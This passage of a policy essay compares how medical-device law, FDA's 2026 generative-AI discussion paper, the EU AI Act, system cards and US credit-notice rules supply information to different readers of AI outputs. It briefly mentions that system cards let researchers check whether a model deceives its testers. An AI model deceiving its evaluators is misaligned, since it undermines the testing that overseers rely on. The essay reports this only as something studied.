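Many manufacturers will build their devices around a foundation model, a large general model that another company has trained. Helsedirektoratet, Norway's health directorate, notes that information about such a model's architecture, training methods and data is often limited, which can make it hard for manufacturers to ensure quality. A manufacturer that lacks this information cannot describe the training data in its instructions.

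FDA suggests voluntary master files in its paper. A model's developer would give FDA confidential information, and a device manufacturer could refer to it in an application with the developer's permission. According to Innolitics, the file might include where the training data came from, known failures in health care, benchmark results for subgroups, and a commitment to announce updates. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, as Applied Clinical Trials (2026) points out, and the manufacturer would still have to show that its own device is safe and effective.

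Master files could help FDA's reviewers without improving device labels. Because the information is confidential, a manufacturer might refer to a file it has never read, and it cannot warn users about a weakness described only there. Adding a second part that manufacturers can read, limited to facts that belong in instructions, would solve much of this problem. Developers could still decline to submit files, and FDA acknowledges that they have "limited incentive to disclose".

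#### Responses to the paper

FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation, supports the two axes but wants objective criteria for placing products on them. It worries that without them, slightly different descriptions of a product could greatly change what FDA requires, and that companies would design around the boundaries.

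The Chamber also opposes treating functions for patients as riskier by default. It contrasts a tool that gathers information for a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medication. That is a fair reason to consider more than who reads the output, but the reader still matters. A patient may follow the advice to change medication before any professional has seen it, which is much less likely when the tool is for doctors.

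Vaidya reports that health care providers want developers to be accountable for these devices. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* describes some lawyers' more basic doubt about whether FDA has authority over devices that can do a doctor's work.

Outside FDA's consultation, the American Medical Association's own policy, summarised in *Make sure health AI works for patients and physicians*, calls for clear labels on AI-generated outputs, including the algorithm's level of confidence. A confidence level is simple to give for a program that reports one finding. But a chatbot's answer may contain ten statements, some certain and some close to guesses, and a single figure for the whole answer would not show which statements are certain.

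A first draft of guidance is now among FDA's priorities, but Covington warned in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (August 2026) that formal policy could be months or years away. Covington also noted that FDA's discussion paper does not help developers work out whether their product is a device.

### Whether an adapted answer can replace a label

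A language model could make tiered disclosure far more precise than any manual can, by fitting each explanation to what the person knows and has just asked, rather than giving one text to clinicians and another to patients. Someone who does not understand "irregular rhythm" could ask again. A Turkish speaker in Germany, who has no right to instructions in Turkish, could get them immediately. Few people read manuals, so an explanation given in reply to a question is more likely to reach them.

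A generated explanation still lacks some useful features of a label. A label includes a limitation whether or not anyone asks about it, while a woman with atrial fibrillation who does not know that her heart check works less well for people like her has no reason to ask. A label also stays the same, so a regulator can check it before sale and a patient's lawyer can read it three years later. If the model that gave the wrong answer also writes the caution about it, the same error can affect both. For example, a model that has mistaken a melanoma for a harmless mole may then give a clear explanation of why the patient need not worry.

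The sensible arrangement is to use both a fixed text and explanations from the model. The manufacturer writes and tests a short text stating the device's limits and the emergency instructions, and the software displays it word for word when needed. The model can then explain that text in simpler words, translate it or answer questions about it. Reviewers can compare samples of these explanations with the fixed text to see whether they left anything out.

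#### How the system would know who is reading

The simplest way to find out whether a user is a clinician or a patient is to ask. But anyone can claim to be a nurse, and some people will if it gets them a fuller answer. Guessing from vocabulary is no more reliable, because people who have lived with a disease for twenty years often write like specialists, and doctors use everyday language when they are tired.

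Guessing whether a user is a professional works worst where professionals are rare. If 20 of every 1,000 people who ask a public chatbot about their health are clinicians, and the software classifies 95% of each group correctly, it will recognise 19 of the 20 clinicians but also mistake 49 of the 980 others for clinicians. Of the 68 people who get the professional version, 49 will be lay people, who will miss any warnings it leaves out.

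A login tied to a register of licensed professionals would be more reliable, as would selling the product only to hospitals. Even then, the software can identify only the account holder, not who is reading. A doctor may show the screen to her patient. A nurse may ask about a lump in her own breast, when she needs a plain instruction to get it examined more than a list of possible diagnoses.

Giving a patient the doctor's version is the more harmful mistake, because the patient may never learn when to call an ambulance. A doctor who gets the patient's version loses a few seconds and can ask for more detail. When software cannot determine whether the reader is a doctor or a patient, it should therefore treat the reader as a lay person, which is also the starting point in American labelling law. The emergency instructions should appear in every version.

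### General-purpose models

People use the same general-purpose model for many tasks, such as writing code, planning holidays, drafting wills and asking about rashes. Most public chatbots are not medical devices, so they have no medical labelling.

The EU's AI Act requires documents for general-purpose AI models, and this duty has applied to new models since August 2025. As in device law, the required content depends on the reader. Article 53 and its annexes require one set of information for authorities, another for firms that build products on the model, and a summary for the public.

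| Reader | What the model's developer must provide |
|---|---|
| The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Technical documentation on the model's design, training, testing and energy use |
| Firms that build AI systems on the model | Information on intended tasks, acceptable uses, inputs and outputs, integration, and the type and origin of the data |
| The public | A summary of the content used for training |

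The document for firms should help a device manufacturer to understand the model's "capabilities and limitations". But the minimum list in Annex XII does not include accuracy figures or results for subgroups, so the manufacturer has to run its own tests before it can write proper instructions for doctors. It still learns more than it might from an American master file, because the Act names firms that build on the model as intended readers of the document. A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence usually does not have to prepare either of the first two documents, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

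The public summary is mainly useful to authors and publishers who want to know whether a developer used their work. It does not help someone decide whether to believe an AI system's answer about a rash.

Developers also publish system cards, long reports on how a model behaved in tests and what safeguards surround it. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, from May 2025, has about 120 pages. California's SB 53, also from 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish at least the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. System cards give researchers and journalists a lot to examine, such as whether a model helps people make weapons or deceives its testers.

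Some cards also cover health. OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5 reports scores on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. Researchers can use such scores to compare models, but they are of little use to a father deciding whether to trust an answer about his baby's fever. The scores are averages over conversations unlike his, and the card does not show which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong.

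That leaves several groups without a document written for them. Ordinary users get a general warning that the chatbot can make mistakes and, in the EU, have a right to know that it is AI. An organisation that subscribes to a chatbot without building anything, such as a small clinic whose staff use it to draft letters, is not a downstream developer, and if the system is not high-risk, Article 13 does not entitle the organisation to instructions. People whom users discuss with a chatbot have even less. A patient whose symptoms a doctor describes to a chatbot is in a similar position to a patient tested with a medical device under device law, except that the doctor has no manual to learn from.

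Some critics would address the problem by limiting what the models do. The MHRA delegates recommended that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice, and The Jerusalem Post reports that the American Medical Association wants to prevent general-purpose chatbots from diagnosing illness without FDA approval. These limits would send people to products with a defined purpose and a label. They would also take away information from people who cannot easily see a doctor, and it would be hard to decide whether a ban on "medical advice" covers a question such as whether it is safe to drink wine while taking ibuprofen.

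### Credit decisions

Credit law entitles an applicant who is refused a loan to reasons. When a lender uses a model to make that decision, the lender is the user and the applicant is the person whose data the model analysed. A patient is in the corresponding position when a clinician uses an AI medical device, but normally receives nothing from the manufacturer.

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender must tell an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. Stating only that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough. According to the official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also entitles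 the applicant to the credit score the lender used, the main factors that lowered the score, and a free copy of the report. The applicant can dispute errors in the report.

The commentary describes how to find the reasons when a scoring system made the decision. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and report the largest shortfalls. Suppose an applicant got 20 points for payment history, against an average of 45, and 10 for length of credit history, against an average of 25. The shortfalls are 25 and 15, so payment history comes first. The lender may instead use the averages for all applicants. If those were 40 and 35, the shortfalls would be 20 and 25, and length of credit history would come first. Both notices would be lawful and accurate. The reasons given therefore depend partly on the lender's choice of comparison,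 which the applicant never sees.

More complex models make this calculation harder, but Regulation B has no exception for them. In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took the view that a lender may not use a model that is too opaque for the lender to give specific reasons. Device law allows such models if the manufacturer shows that they work.

The difference between the two bodies of law makes some sense. A doctor can follow up a flagged heart recording with an ultrasound to find out whether the patient is ill. A lender never learns whether the person it refused would have repaid, so nobody can easily measure how often refusals are wrong. The reason for a refusal is therefore one of the few things an applicant can examine. She may notice, for example, that the late payments on her record belong to someone with the same name.

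Credit notices have weaknesses that device law avoids. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can give "length of residence" as a reason and leave her to guess whether she has moved too often or too recently. No rule requires lenders to test whether people understand the notice. The applicant also does not learn how often the model wrongly refuses people like her, whereas a device's instructions should include this kind of information.

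A medical version of the credit notice would also miss the people who most need one. Lenders must give the notice when they refuse credit. The equivalent in screening would be a positive result, but patients with a positive result will usually get a further test and talk to a doctor. A woman whose cancer the software missed would get no notice, because her result was negative.

The EU will apply both labelling and explanation duties to AI used in credit decisions. The AI Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, so from December 2027 a lender should get instructions from the model's provider, and a refused applicant will be able to ask the lender to explain the model's role. Neither document can replace the other. A loan officer could learn from the instructions that the model does poorly for recent immigrants, while an immigrant could learn from the explanation that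 her short credit history counted against her.

### Which parts carry over

Naming the intended reader works for almost any AI system. It takes little effort, and it forces developers to notice that a system card written for researchers doesn't help a clinic's receptionist. But a company could name whichever reader is convenient, for instance by putting "for professionals only" on a website that anyone can open. Medical device law limits this by treating advertising as evidence of a device's real purpose. For other AI systems, a regulator could compare the named reader with the people who actually use the product. A chatbot company with millions of conversations has a fair idea of who its users are.

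Comprehension testing should also be used beyond medical devices, and credit notices would be an easy place to start. A lender could show 300 people the words "length of residence" and ask what they would do to improve their chances of getting credit. If most of them answered wrong, the lender would know that its notice, though accurate, was no use to applicants.

Testing is more expensive for open-ended systems. With 40 situations and 15 participants for each, a company would need 600 sessions, and the next model update could make the results out of date. After each major update, the company could retest only the few situations that account for much of the danger, such as chest pain, a suicidal message or a question about a child's dose of medicine. It doesn't need to repeat all 600 sessions every few weeks, which opponents can reasonably argue no company will do.

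Stating a system's limits for a defined use also works well for narrow AI systems outside medicine. If a school buys software that predicts which pupils will drop out, its counsellors need to know how many flagged pupils would have stayed anyway and for which pupils the predictions are less accurate. The positive predictive value matters for the same reason as in a clinic, and it varies between schools as it does between clinics.

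For a general-purpose model, a developer could state such limits one use at a time. American device directions must cover a device's common uses. Similarly, a chatbot could have short texts on its most common risky uses and show them when someone starts to ask about symptoms or debts. The strongest objection is that a developer that explains how to use its chatbot for symptoms may be creating legal evidence that the chatbot is a device, because FDA can infer a medical purpose from what a company publishes. The developer's lawyers will tell it to publish only a general disclaimer. FDA could remove much of this fear by announcing that it would not treat an honest warning as a claim of medical purpose, though it would then have to watch for advertisements presented as warnings.

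Regulators cannot approve an AI system's exact text before sale if the system generates that text in use. They also cannot assume that a professional will catch mistakes, since many people turn to chatbots because no professional is available. The design of these systems therefore has to provide more of the protection that device law expects from doctors and manuals. If someone describes crushing chest pain, a chatbot that first tells them to call an ambulance will protect more people than a sentence in a system card.
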